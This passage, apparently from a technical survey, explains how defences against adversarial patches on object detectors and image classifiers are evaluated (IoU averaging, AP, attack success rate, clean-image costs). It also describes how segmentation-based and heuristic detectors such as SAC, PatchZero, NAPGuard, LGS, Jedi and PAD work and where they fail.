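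For a whole test set there are two ways to average. Zheng and colleagues report both:

$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_n TP_n}{\sum_n (TP_n + FP_n + FN_n)}, \qquad \text{per image} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{TP_n}{TP_n + FP_n + FN_n}$$

where $n$ runs over the $N$ images. The pooled version adds up all the pixels first, so large patches dominate it. Take one image with a patch of 10,000 pixels, of which the detector marks 9,000, and another with a patch of 100 pixels that it misses. The pooled IoU is 0.89 and the per-image IoU is 0.45. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, recommend reporting per-image scores as well as the pooled score, because small objects can be critical in uses such as driving.

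Zheng and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two averages shows how a defence tends to mask images. PAD, which sometimes marks large areas of background as patch, has a lower pooled score than per-image score. SAC, which makes small masks and does best on large patches, has a higher pooled score. The gap is a reasonable hint but not a dependable test. NutNet also has a higher pooled score, which should mean that it rarely mistakes background for patch, but Zheng and colleagues elsewhere list it among the defences that tend to do so.

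### Whether the protected model works again

The mask's purpose is to protect a model, so many papers measure that model's performance instead. For object detectors, the usual metric is average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is high enough, usually at least 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold for boxes makes the object detector find more objects but also make more mistakes. AP averages precision over the resulting recall levels.

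To get AP after defence, researchers attack the images, apply the defence, run the object detector on the result and compute AP for the attacked objects, such as people. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, AP for people was 92.70% on clean images and 30.74% under attack, averaged over 11 object detectors. The NutNet defence raised it to 76.53%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. For attacks that make an object detector report people who aren't there, a lower AP means a better defence.

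Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended error, but papers disagree about which images belong in the denominator. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) uses only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, since an image it already got wrong would otherwise count as a success. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) is stricter. It uses only images in which the model still detects the person behind a plain grey square of the same size as the patch, and measures how many of those detections fail with the adversarial patch. Without this control, ASR can include failures that occur simply because the patch covers part of the body.

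Evaluators also have to choose which attacks a detector should catch. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) scored several detectors separately on patches that fooled the model and patches that failed to. On photographs with a single patch, Jedi (a defence that covers unusually complex regions) had an accuracy of 89% for successful attacks and 50% for failed ones. The version tested raises an alarm only if covering the suspicious region changes the model's prediction, and covering a failed patch leaves the prediction unchanged. The paper's own detector, which does not use the final prediction, scored above 96% on both.

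Which of these scores is fairer depends on the purpose. A failed patch does no harm, but an operator may still want to know that someone is attempting an attack. Zimmer and colleagues do not separate failed patches from successful ones. In some of their drives, the pattern failed to fool the classifier in 15% to 16% of the frames, so some of the 293 missed images may have been harmless.

### Why the best locator was not the best protector

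Zheng and colleagues got the best masks from NAPGuard and the lowest ASR from NutNet, but the average difference in protection was small, with a mean AP of 75.94% for NAPGuard and 76.53% for NutNet. NutNet had a clearer lead in the lowest AP recorded in any test, which was 55.79% with NutNet and 46.93% with NAPGuard.

Accurate masks help, but they don't guarantee protection. DM-NAP uses a diffusion model to make a patch that looks like a Pomeranian. On this patch, NAPGuard's masks had a pooled IoU of 35% and NutNet's only 13%, but AP rose from 71% to 74% with NAPGuard and to 81% with NutNet. On some noisier patches, NAPGuard both located the patch better and protected better.

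This is partly because IoU penalises all errors equally, while only some of them affect the object detector. Suppose one defence marks 70% of patches perfectly and misses the rest, while another covers every patch but also marks an area of empty wall three times the patch's size. The first has a mean per-image IoU of 0.70 and leaves 30% of the attacks untouched. The second has an IoU of 0.25 but may stop every attack, because blacking out a wall rarely hides a person.

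It also matters where the extra masked area falls, since PAD's masks sometimes cover people. A mask that is too small can be harmless if it covers enough of the pattern to disrupt it, but the slivers that PatchZero left unmasked were harmful.

Even a perfect mask does not restore what was behind the patch. When Xu and colleagues gave their pipeline the true location of every patch, accuracy on the aerial pictures reached 87.2%, compared with 92.9% without an attack, so the remaining loss does not come from detection errors. Zheng and colleagues tried filling the masked area with black, grey or a reconstruction of the background, and found that the choice made little difference overall.

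From these results, Zheng and colleagues conclude that AP for the attacked object, not the accuracy of the masks, is consistent with how well a defence performs. That is close to true by definition, since they measure performance by AP and ASR. The useful part of the finding is that accuracy in locating patches is not enough to show that a defence protects anything.

### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

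A defence that alters images can make detection worse when there is no attack. To test this, Zheng and colleagues ran nine defences on clean images and measured AP for people, again averaged over 11 object detectors.

| Defence | AP on clean images | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70% | 30.74% |
| SAC | 92.70% | 60.88% |
| Adyolo | 92.69% | 63.12% |
| NAPGuard | 92.68% | 75.94% |
| PAD | 91.41% | 76.12% |
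| Zmask | 90.99% | 56.71% |
| NutNet | 89.41% | 76.53% |
| Jedi | 87.86% | 58.85% |
| LGS | 86.64% | 71.58% |
| DIFFender | 86.55% | 56.23% |

SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard, the three defences that barely reduce performance on clean images, all use networks trained to recognise patches. These networks usually detect nothing to remove in a clean image. The other defences rely on more general signs, such as abrupt changes between pixels, which ordinary objects can also have.

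NutNet lowers AP by 3.3 points on clean images and raises it by almost 46 points on attacked ones. As a rough estimate, treating AP as if it averaged evenly over images, NutNet raises the overall score only if more than about 7% of images show an attack. Someone might still use it when attacks are rarer, because a single successful attack on a car can matter more than many small errors, but the averages alone do not justify that choice.

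The averages also hide large differences between object detectors. On YOLOv7, NutNet lowered AP from 95.58% to 87.20% on clean images, and even under attack it lowered AP from 65.14% to 63.66%.

The infrared detector does not alter the image, so its only errors on clean signs are false alarms. Zimmer and colleagues report the share of clean images that raise no alarm as "CA" (clean accuracy) and list it beside the clean accuracy of smoothing and adversarial training. For those defences, CA is the share of clean signs that the classifier read correctly. A sign that raises no alarm in the detector could still be misclassified.

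### Which metric to use for which question

| Question | Metric | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How many attacks cause an alarm? | Recall | Whether failed attacks count |
| How often does a clean image cause an alarm? | False-alarm rate | How many clean images, and how varied |
| How likely is an alarm to be real? | Precision | Whether attacks are as rare in the test as in use |
| How good is the balance of misses and false alarms at one threshold? | F1-score | The score for flagging everything; whether it counts images, objects or pixels |
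| How well do the scores separate attacked from clean images? | AUC or EER | Error rates at the threshold actually used |
| How well does the mask fit the patch? | IoU | Whether the average is pooled or per image |
| Does the object detector find the attacked objects again? | AP after defence | AP without the attack, and without the defence |
| How often does the attacker still succeed? | ASR | Which images count, and what a plain grey patch would do |
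| What does the defence cost without an attack? | AP or accuracy on clean images | Results for each protected model |

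## How do trained segmenters mark a patch pixel by pixel?

A patch segmenter is a network that labels each pixel as patch or not. It learns everything it can recognise from attack images, often tens of thousands of them, whereas the infrared detector needed them only to set one number. The segmenter can therefore pick up much subtler evidence than a segment count, but it may miss attacks that don't resemble the ones made for its training.

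SAC first uses a segmenter to produce a rough mask. Shape completion then extends the mask to whole squares in case the segmenter missed part of the patch.

### Training on ready-made patches

The segmenter is a U-Net, a type of network first developed for biomedical images. It shrinks the input image $x$ in stages to gather context, enlarges it again, and returns a map of the same size as the input. Each value in the map, $g_\theta(x)_{ij}$, is the estimated probability that the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ belongs to a patch, where $\theta$ is the network's weights.

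To make training data, Liu and colleagues attacked a standard object detector, Faster R-CNN, with patches of 100×100 pixels. They made 55,000 attacked images from each of two collections, COCO (everyday photographs) and xView (overhead imagery). They had pasted in the patches themselves, so they knew the true mask $M$ for every image. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the map and this mask:

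$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\sum_{i,j} \Big[ M_{ij} \log g_\theta(x)_{ij} + (1 - M_{ij}) \log\big(1 - g_\theta(x)_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

A patch pixel adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives it a 0.9 probability of belonging to a patch, and 2.3 if the network gives it 0.1. About 30% of the time, Liu and colleagues replaced the attacked image with the clean original, so that the network also learned not to mark pixels in ordinary images. The rough mask contains every pixel with a probability above 0.5.

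### Training on patches that fool the segmenter

To prepare for adaptive attackers, Liu and colleagues used self adversarial training, in which they attacked the segmenter themselves. For an image $x$ and a location $l$, they looked for the patch that causes the largest segmentation error:

$$\hat{p}(x, l) = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big( g_\theta(A(p, x, l)),\, M \big)$$

They then trained the segmenter to find these patches while still marking nothing in clean images:

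$$\min_\theta \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(g_\theta(x), 0\big) + (1-\lambda) \, \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(g_\theta(A(\hat{p}(x,l), x, l)),\, M\big)$$

Here $A$ pastes the patch into the image as before, 0 is an empty mask, and $\lambda$ (set to 0.3) is the weight on clean images. Each patch targets the segmenter's current weights, so the patches change as the segmenter improves.

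The object detector doesn't appear in either formula, so the patches don't need to fool it, and the segmenter can go in front of any object detector. This might also help with generalisation, since the segmenter isn't limited to patterns that exploit one model's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues say it makes the segmenter better at detecting any "patch-like" area. But the search doesn't push the pixels towards a picture of a dog or a flower, so "patch-like" still means something close to optimised noise. This fits SAC's failure on the naturalistic GNAP patches.

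### Extending the mask to whole squares

Even a well-trained segmenter can leave holes in the mask. If the patch is a square of known size, a simple remedy is to cover every square that the rough mask could plausibly represent.

To decide what is plausible, Liu and colleagues use the Hamming distance $d_H$, the number of pixels on which two masks disagree. Let $R$ be the rough mask and $S$ a list of possible edge lengths. The completed mask is

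$$\hat{M} = \bigcup_{s \in S} \big\{\, Q \;:\; Q \text{ is an } s \times s \text{ square and } d_H(R, Q) \le \gamma s^2 \,\big\}$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest error allowed, as a fraction of the square's area. The guarantee follows directly. If the true patch is one of the squares under consideration and the rough mask is within $\gamma$ of it, the patch is itself one of the squares $Q$, so the completed mask covers all of it.

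If the segmenter misses 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a 100×100 patch and wrongly marks 500 pixels elsewhere, its mask differs from the true mask on 2,500 pixels, a relative distance of 0.25. The completed mask therefore covers the whole patch for any $\gamma$ of at least 0.25.

A larger $\gamma$ tolerates more errors but hides more of the picture. Even if the rough mask is perfect, a square shifted sideways by 12 pixels differs from it on only 2,400 pixels, so at $\gamma = 0.25$ the completed mask extends 12 pixels beyond the patch on each side.

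In practice, the segmenter's error isn't known in advance, so SAC tries a series of values, $\gamma_t = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,t-1}$. The series starts at 0.10, 0.37 and 0.56 and ends just below 1 after 15 steps. SAC stops as soon as any square qualifies, and if none does, it treats the image as having no patch. Liu and colleagues chose the constants by trying 48 combinations on 200 xView images under attack. With the smallest patches, the object detector's score varied from 12.7 to 19.2 depending on the combination.

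### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on the size of the segmenter's error, which has no upper limit. If the segmenter misses a patch completely, there is no partial mask to complete. The guarantee also covers only the mask, not the object detector's predictions.

Stopping at the first match weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the segmenter marks only a 50×50 corner of a 100×100 patch. A 50×50 square fits this mark perfectly, so SAC stops at $\gamma = 0.10$ and leaves almost three quarters of the patch visible. The true patch has a relative distance of 0.75, so SAC would have covered it only at a much larger $\gamma$.

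The formula also assumes that there is one patch and that it is not too large. The distance between the rough mask and a square is

$$d_H(R, Q) = s^2 + |R| - 2\,|R \cap Q|$$

where the bars count pixels. Since $\gamma$ is always below 1, a square can qualify only if it contains more than half of all the marked pixels in the image. If there are two equal patches far apart, no square does, so the completed mask is empty even if the segmenter found both patches perfectly. The same happens with a single patch of more than twice the area of the largest square on the list. For COCO the largest square was 125×125 pixels, so a perfectly segmented 200×200 patch would also produce an empty mask.

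For patches of unknown shape, Liu and colleagues suggest combining the completed mask with the rough one, which also helps here. SAC then keeps whatever the segmenter found, but the guarantee still applies only to squares of the listed sizes. Gu and Jafarnejadsani (2025) write in *Segment and Recover* that existing patch defences struggle when patches vary in scale, as a patch on a road sign does when a car approaches.

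### SAC's results in its own tests

Liu and colleagues measured mean average precision (mAP), which averages AP over all object categories, on 1,000 test images from each collection. On COCO, Faster R-CNN scored 49.0% on clean images, with or without SAC. Patches of 100×100 pixels reduced the score to 14.4% without a defence and to 45.0% with SAC.

They also attacked the segmenter, shape completion and object detector together, and SAC still scored 44.0%. Three defences that smooth or compress the image scored between 35% and 38% against patches not designed to evade them, but 18% or less under adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues later found an adaptive attack that bypassed SAC.

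The adaptive tests also show how much each part of SAC contributed:

| mAP under adaptive attack, 100×100 patches | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4% | 5.3% |
| Segmenter trained on ready-made patches | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| With self adversarial training | 40.5% | 15.4% |
| With shape completion as well | 44.0% | 22.1% |
| No attack | 49.0% | 27.2% |

On COCO, the segmenter trained only on fifty thousand examples of patches was barely better than no defence once the attacker took it into account, and most of the improvement came from self adversarial training. On xView, shape completion contributed more. Liu and colleagues did not report how the basic segmenter performed against patches made without taking it into account, so we can't tell whether self adversarial training also helps against an unfamiliar attack by someone who doesn't know about SAC.

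The reported failures are of three kinds. Very rarely, the segmenter misses the patch. More often, on COCO, the object detector mistakes the black square left by removing the patch for a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. In other cases, the patch covers the object, so removing the patch doesn't help.

### How new were the new attacks?

The SAC paper claims that the defence generalises to unseen shapes, weaker patches and unseen attack methods. Liu and colleagues tested all three using adaptive attacks, which makes their tests harder than many other tests of generalisation.

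The SAC paper tested circular, rectangular, elliptical, diamond and triangular patches with the same number of pixels as the square patch. SAC remained far better than no defence, although the mask was sometimes larger than the patch because shape completion still searched for squares. The new shapes are a real change for shape completion but a smaller one for the segmenter, which labels pixels and has no rule about outlines. The patch textures still came from the same kind of attack.

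Segment and Complete (SAC) tested weaker patches on xView by limiting how far each pixel could change, from the full range down to a tenth of it. SAC performed worse as the patches became harder to see, but it still helped.

The training patches came from projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves each pixel a small fixed step in whichever direction increases the loss. The new methods were DPatch, an early attack designed for object detectors, and MIM, a relative of PGD in which each step also takes earlier steps into account. On COCO, with patches of 100×100 pixels, the results were:

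| Attack | mAP without defence | mAP with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| MIM | 14.2% | 43.5% |
| DPatch | 29.1% | 44.1% |

The scores with SAC are almost the same for all three attacks, even though DPatch did much less damage to the undefended model. The segmenter therefore probably found nearly all of the patches, and most of the remaining drop in score probably came from patches covering objects. SAC also worked with another object detector, SSD, without retraining the segmenter.

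These methods count as unseen under the definition used here, but their patches have a lot in common with the training patches. In each case, an optimiser filled a region with whatever pixels did the most harm in that image, with no penalty for abrupt changes between pixels, no restriction to printable colours and no generative model to keep the result looking like a photograph. The tests show that SAC doesn't depend on the details of one optimiser, but they provide little evidence about how it handles patches designed to look ordinary.

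### Eleven photographs against three

All of these results come from patches pasted into image files. For physical patches, Liu and colleagues used APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real scenes. APRICOT gives only a box around each patch, so three annotators outlined the patches by hand. The team released the outlines as APRICOT-Mask, the first public dataset with pixel-level masks of physical patches.

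Printed patches look different depending on the angle and the light, so instead of testing the segmenter they had trained on COCO, they trained a larger U-Net on photographs of 54 of the patches and tested it on 138 photographs of the other six. An attack counted as successful if Faster R-CNN predicted the attacker's chosen object at the patch's location with a confidence above 0.3.

The attack success rate fell from 7.97% without a defence to 2.17% with SAC, or from 11 of the 138 photographs to 3. The attack failed on the other 127 even without a defence, so they couldn't show whether SAC restores a correct prediction. The best of the other defences allowed 7 successes, four more than SAC, but the test used only six patches, and one or two of them could account for the whole difference. Scoring the masks would have used all 138 photographs, but Liu and colleagues report only the success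 rate.

The result is encouraging, but it is very weak evidence that SAC works on physical attacks. The six test patches were new, but they came from the same project and the same family of attacks as the 54 used in training. The result is also no evidence that a segmenter trained on digital patches can find printed ones, because the team trained a new segmenter for printed patches. Better tests need more photographs, which are expensive to take and annotate, and *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still describes the supply of benchmark patch data as limited.

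### Learning the mask from the damage

An earlier defence used a U-Net without ever giving it a true mask. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, placed the network in front of an object detector and trained it to reduce the detector's errors on attacked images. If $g_\xi$ is the masking network, $f$ the object detector, $x'$ the image with patch $p$ and $y$ the correct boxes and labels, the objective is

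$$\min_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{p} \; \mathcal{L}\big( f(x' \odot g_\xi(x')),\, y \big) \Big]$$

Here $g_\xi$ gives values near 1 to pixels to keep. The network learns to remove whatever harms detection, which is closer to the real aim than matching the patch's outline, but training depends on a particular object detector.

Chiang and colleagues also tested patches that differed from those in training. On photographs of pedestrians, the defended detector had an mAP of 88.6% when the patches had the usual size and position. The mAP dropped to between 81.0% and 82.5% when they moved the patches, resized them or changed their proportions. This loss is modest, but the attack didn't change much either.

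### PatchZero

Xu and colleagues built PatchZero on the same principle as SAC but made different choices. Their segmenter is a PSPNet, a larger network that combines information from several scales, and they started from weights already trained on ordinary images. They trained it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with patches of random sizes and positions. There is no shape completion. PatchZero instead enlarges the mask by a few pixels in every direction, to catch any patch pixels left at the border, and fills the region with the average colour of the dataset:

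$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \hat{M}) + \bar{x} \odot \hat{M}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average colour. Without the assumption of a square, it can handle several patches or odd shapes, but it has nothing to repair a large hole in the mask.

PatchZero trains its segmenter in two stages. At first, the patches target only the protected model. Once the segmenter begins to find them reliably, Xu and colleagues switch to patches that target both the segmenter and the protected model, and generate new ones at every training step. They found that joint attacks were no use at the beginning, because an untrained segmenter gives the attack misleading gradients. SAC's self adversarial training, by contrast, targets only the segmenter. PatchZero's second stage is closer to what a real adaptive attacker would do, but it needs access to the protected model.

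PatchZero's pixel-level F1-scores of about 99% were for aerial and satellite pictures. On clean ones, the segmenter wrongly marked only about one pixel in 200,000, or one for every three pictures. Xu and colleagues give no F1-score for ImageNet, whose photographs are much more varied, but their accuracy results suggest that PatchZero located patches less reliably there. Under the joint version of the PGD attack, accuracy was about 7 points lower than with a perfect mask on the aerial pictures, and 26 points lower on ImageNet.

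To test generalisation, they trained the segmenter on one of three attacks on ImageNet and tested it on all three. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, while Carlini-Wagner is a different optimisation method that produces subtler patches. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after PatchZero removed the patches:

| Trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on AutoPGD | Tested on Carlini-Wagner |
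|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.07% | 80.18% | 71.67% |
| AutoPGD | 81.07% | 81.13% | 66.97% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 80.71% | 80.72% | 77.41% |

Segmenters trained on PGD or AutoPGD defend well against the other attack, with only small drops, but the two attacks are closely related. Xu and colleagues conclude more broadly that training on one attack defends quite effectively against the others, which is a generous description of the Carlini-Wagner results in the last column. Without a defence, accuracy under that attack was about 50%, compared with 82% on clean images. The segmenter trained on AutoPGD recovered a little over half of that loss, and the one trained on Carlini-Wagner patches recovered about 87%.

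The Carlini-Wagner attack did the least damage to the undefended classifier, yet it was the most useful for training the segmenter. Xu and colleagues suggest that a segmenter that can find subtle patches can also find obvious ones, while the reverse doesn't hold. If this is right, designers should choose training patches for how hard they are to see rather than how much damage they do. No patch in this experiment was designed to evade the segmenter, so the results don't show whether the same applies to adaptive attacks.

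PatchZero also generalised to new patch shapes. A version trained only on square patches was tested on diamonds, octagons and rectangles. These patches reduced an object detector's mAP from 27.33% to zero without a defence, and to 20.67% with PatchZero.

PatchZero fails in much the same ways as SAC. Sometimes a few adversarial pixels remain visible, and sometimes the patch covers the main object. The segmenter can also miss a patch, which matters more for generalisation. In the example Xu and colleagues show, this happened because the patch's texture resembled the background. They based PatchZero on the observation that patches are highly textured and look different from natural images, but an attacker can choose to make a patch that looks like part of a natural image.

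### Drawing a box around the patch

A detector can also treat a patch as one more kind of object. *Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) does this with Ad-YOLO, a modified version of the object detector YOLOv2. For each candidate box, YOLOv2 produces five numbers for the position, size and confidence, and one more for each object class. Ad-YOLO adds a number for the class "patch". It learns to detect the person and the patch together, even when they overlap, and removes nothing from the image.

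Ji and colleagues made 200 patches with the method behind the Leuven square. They attacked YOLOv2, retrained it on the resulting patches, and repeated this until they had four versions of the model. They ran five attacks on each version and saved ten patches from each attack. They trained Ad-YOLO on 160 of the patches and held back the other 40.

AP for people was 79.70% on the training images with the training patches, and 77.82% when both the images and the patches were new. This small drop may overstate how well the method generalises, because the held-back patches could be very similar to the training ones. Ji and colleagues note that patches made against the same version of the model differ little, and they don't explain how they chose the 40 held-back patches. If they chose at random, most of these patches were snapshots from runs that had also supplied training patches.

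A better test used a new patch made with full access to Ad-YOLO. Ad-YOLO's AP for people was then 80.31%, compared with 33.93% for plain YOLOv2 tested with a patch made against it. The attack method was still the same. For physical patches, Ji and colleagues show only photographs from two scenes, without success rates.

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case of naturalistic patches. It uses a separate object detector, based on YOLOv5, whose only class is "patch". Wu and colleagues observed that most patches have much more fine detail than their surroundings, while naturalistic ones blend in. A network trained in the usual way may rely on this contrast and fail when it is absent.

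They therefore trained the network on sharpened copies of the images as well as the originals. Sharpening adds fine detail everywhere, so the patch stands out less. The sharpened image is $G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x$, where $\nabla^2$ is the Laplacian, a filter that responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The training objective is

$$\min \; (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_d(x) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_d(G(x)) + \beta\,\big\lVert F(x) - F(G(x)) \big\rVert^2$$

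where $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the usual loss for finding the patch, $F$ gives the network's internal features, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term pushes the network to respond in the same way to both copies, and so to rely on features that survive when the contrast is gone. When the finished detector is in use, NAPGuard also blurs regions that seem rich in natural detail before it looks for patches.

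Wu and colleagues assembled 25 patches from eight attack methods. They used only seven of the patches in training, five noisy ones from one method and two pictures of dogs from GNAP. This is a much better test of generalisation than Ad-YOLO's, because six of the eight methods were new to the detector. AP for patches made by DM-NAP, the diffusion-based method, rose from 54% with ordinary training to 99%. For LAP, another naturalistic method, it rose from 36% to 86%.

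Nearly all of the improvement came from the change in training. The blurring added only 0.35 points over the whole test set. Wu and colleagues chose its strength using images from that set, though other reasonable settings gave almost the same result. The method also depends on the network, as average AP for naturalistic patches rose by only 2.6 points with the much smaller YOLOv3-tiny.

All the test patches were digitally pasted onto people in photographs, at only two relative sizes. Later tests on other photographs produced much lower scores, which *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) attributes to small objects.

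Boxes take less work to annotate than masks, and one correct box covers a rectangular patch completely, without the holes that SAC has to fill. But a box fits an irregularly shaped sticker badly, and around a patterned shirt and trousers it would enclose most of the person. Erasing the box would then hide the person from the object detector, as the attacker intended.

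## How do detectors find suspicious regions without training on attacks?

A patch segmenter can miss a patch whose texture is unlike those in its training images. To avoid this, other detectors measure a property that their designers believe patches share, such as abrupt edges or unpredictable pixels, and flag regions where it is unusually strong. If the designers are right, these detectors should also catch patches that nobody has made yet. But they all have thresholds, and some have small trained parts, so it matters how the designers set or train these.

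### Abrupt changes between pixels

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, started from the observation that noisy patches pack many abrupt changes into a small area. Their defence, LGS, computes the gradient at each pixel, which measures how quickly the brightness changes there:

$$\lVert \nabla x \rVert = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}$$

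Here $a$ and $b$ are the horizontal and vertical directions. LGS rescales the gradients to run from 0 to 1 across the image and divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels. It ignores every block with an average of 0.1 or less and darkens the rest:

$$\hat{x} = x \odot \big(1 - \lambda\, \hat{g}(x)\big)$$

where $\hat{g}$ is the remaining gradient map and $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel with a gradient of 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and any pixel above about 0.43 turns black.

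LGS has no trained parts, but Naseer and colleagues tried five strengths ($\lambda$) against LaVAN, an attack that puts a small noisy square away from the main object. When the square covered 4% of the image, an ImageNet classifier's accuracy was 0.78% without a defence, 55.67% at $\lambda = 1.5$ and 69.37% at $\lambda = 2.3$. On clean images, accuracy fell from 75.61% without LGS to 72.72% at the weaker of these settings and 71.05% at the stronger. On 1,000 images that the classifier had misclassified because of a toaster patch, LGS raised accuracy to 90.5%.

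They also attacked LGS with a method that computes each change to the patch as if the smoothing left the image unchanged. This attack succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 88% for an attack on the undefended classifier.

Neither LaVAN nor the toaster attack penalises abrupt changes, so LGS is well suited to detecting both. A smoother patch may fall below the threshold, and harmless detail such as a fence or a page of text can exceed it. The rescaling is another weakness because the sharpest edge in the picture sets the scale, so one very strong edge lowers the score of everything else, including the patch.

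### Unpredictable pixels

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, used entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess a pixel's value. If grey level $k$ fills a share $p_k$ of a window, the window's entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A window with 16 equally frequent grey levels has an entropy of 4 bits, because each of the 16 levels contributes 1/16 × 4 bits. A window with two levels that fill 90% and 10% of it has only 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits, because guessing the more common level is right 90% of the time.

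Tarchoun and colleagues compared patches with random crops from photographs and found that the patches' mean entropy was at least 30% higher, though the two ranges overlapped. When they optimised a patch starting from a uniform square, its entropy soon approached that of random noise.

Harmless textures can have high entropy too. The supplement to *PAD* (2024), a later defence, shows shelves of goods with high entropy almost everywhere. A window on such a shelf with 100 equally frequent grey levels would have 6.6 bits, well above the 4 bits in the first example. Entropy also ignores how the pixels are arranged, so a smoothly shaded wall with 64 equally frequent levels has 6 bits, more than the 1 bit of a black and white checkerboard.

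Jedi therefore compares each window with what is normal for clean images. It keeps windows above

$$\text{threshold} = \mu_{\text{clean}} + (w_{\text{tolerance}} + w_{\text{image}})\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images from the same dataset. The first weight reflects how cautious the operator wants to be, and the second adjusts for the current picture. Jedi then drops scattered windows and passes the rest to an autoencoder, a network that here learns to turn an incomplete mask into a whole one. Finally, it fills the masked area with colours from around it.

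Tarchoun and colleagues trained Jedi's autoencoder on masks of simulated patches in likely positions, shapes and sizes, so it learned the outlines of likely patches but not their textures. They also searched for the window size that performed best. To use Jedi as an attack alarm, Byrd Victorica and colleagues had to add another threshold, on the autoencoder's output.

On indoor pictures of people, the patch reduced AP from 91.47% to 39.60%, and Jedi raised it to 88.21%. On busier outdoor pictures from INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, the patch reduced AP from 53.22% to 12.17%, and Jedi raised it to 28.03%. Jedi's masks reached an IoU above 0.5 for 87% to 93% of patches in three of the tests, but for only 38.8% of naturalistic patches on INRIA, where LGS reached 73.1%. Tarchoun and colleagues still describe Jedi as robust to naturalistic patches because it restored predictions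 about as often as with ordinary ones.

To test whether an attacker could avoid high entropy, Tarchoun and colleagues made patches with an entropy limit, merging similar colours until each patch met it. These patches partly evaded Jedi, but their success rate fell from 64% to 8%. Tarchoun and colleagues suggest that patches may inherently need high entropy because they have to pack a lot of information into a small area. One test of one search method is not enough to support that claim. The black and white stickers on the stop sign fooled a classifier despite having almost no variety of tone, although they only had to work on one kind of sign.

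### Unusual activations and poor reconstructions

Z-mask uses the activations inside the protected network, on the reasoning that a small patch must produce very strong ones to override the rest of the picture. It compares each activation $h$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of activations on clean images:

$$z = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

High values matter most when they fill a connected area, so Z-mask averages values over neighbourhoods. It then combines maps from shallow and deep layers and masks the corresponding part of the input. The means and deviations are computed from one network's activations on one set of clean images, so a new network or a very different setting would need new ones. The method will probably struggle with a pattern that covers a whole garment, because each part can contribute a little to the attack without producing extreme activations.

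NutNet scores blocks of the image without using the protected network. It passes each block through an autoencoder trained on clean images to reproduce its input. The score for a block $b$ with $m$ values is the average squared error, $\lVert b - r(b) \rVert^2 / m$, where $r(b)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. Blocks that resemble the training data should have low errors, and patches should have high ones. However, an autoencoder that reconstructs too well will also reproduce the patch, and an ordinary object with a rare texture may look like an attack. The second problem may be one reason NutNet lowers AP on clean images.

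DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. It adds noise to the image, has the model remove it, and looks for regions where the results differ. The same model then repaints those regions. Text prompts guide both detection and repainting, and DIFFender tunes these prompts on a small number of attacked images with known masks. Because the diffusion model is pretrained, DIFFender needs far fewer attacks than SAC, but it does still learn from them.

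*DiffPAD* (2025) avoids the fine-tuning by using a pre-trained diffusion model to restore the picture as if it were a low-resolution copy. It then looks for patches where the restoration fails. The paper proves that an upper bound on the restoration error grows linearly with the patch's size. This suggests that small patches are harder to find, although the bound doesn't determine the actual error for any particular patch.

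### PAD

In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) combine two cues with a general segmentation model. They argue that any patch differs from its surroundings in content, because the attacker made it separately, and in image quality, because it came from a different source. They say that neither property depends on the patches' appearance, size, shape or number.

To measure the first property, PAD slides a window over the image and computes the mutual information between each window $A$ and each of its four neighbours $B$:

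$$I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B)$$

$H(A,B)$ is the entropy of pairs of pixel values, with one value from each window. If knowing one window makes the other easier to guess, the pairs are more predictable and the mutual information is high. Two neighbouring areas of the same brick wall should share more information than the wall and a poster on it. PAD averages the four values to make a heat map.

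The published equations don't quite match this reasoning. A patch should have low mutual information, but the next steps keep the highest values in the mutual information map, and Jing and colleagues describe no step that inverts it. According to the supplement, crowded shelves get low values because neighbouring goods resemble each other. Such similarity should produce high mutual information, which suggests that the code does invert the map.

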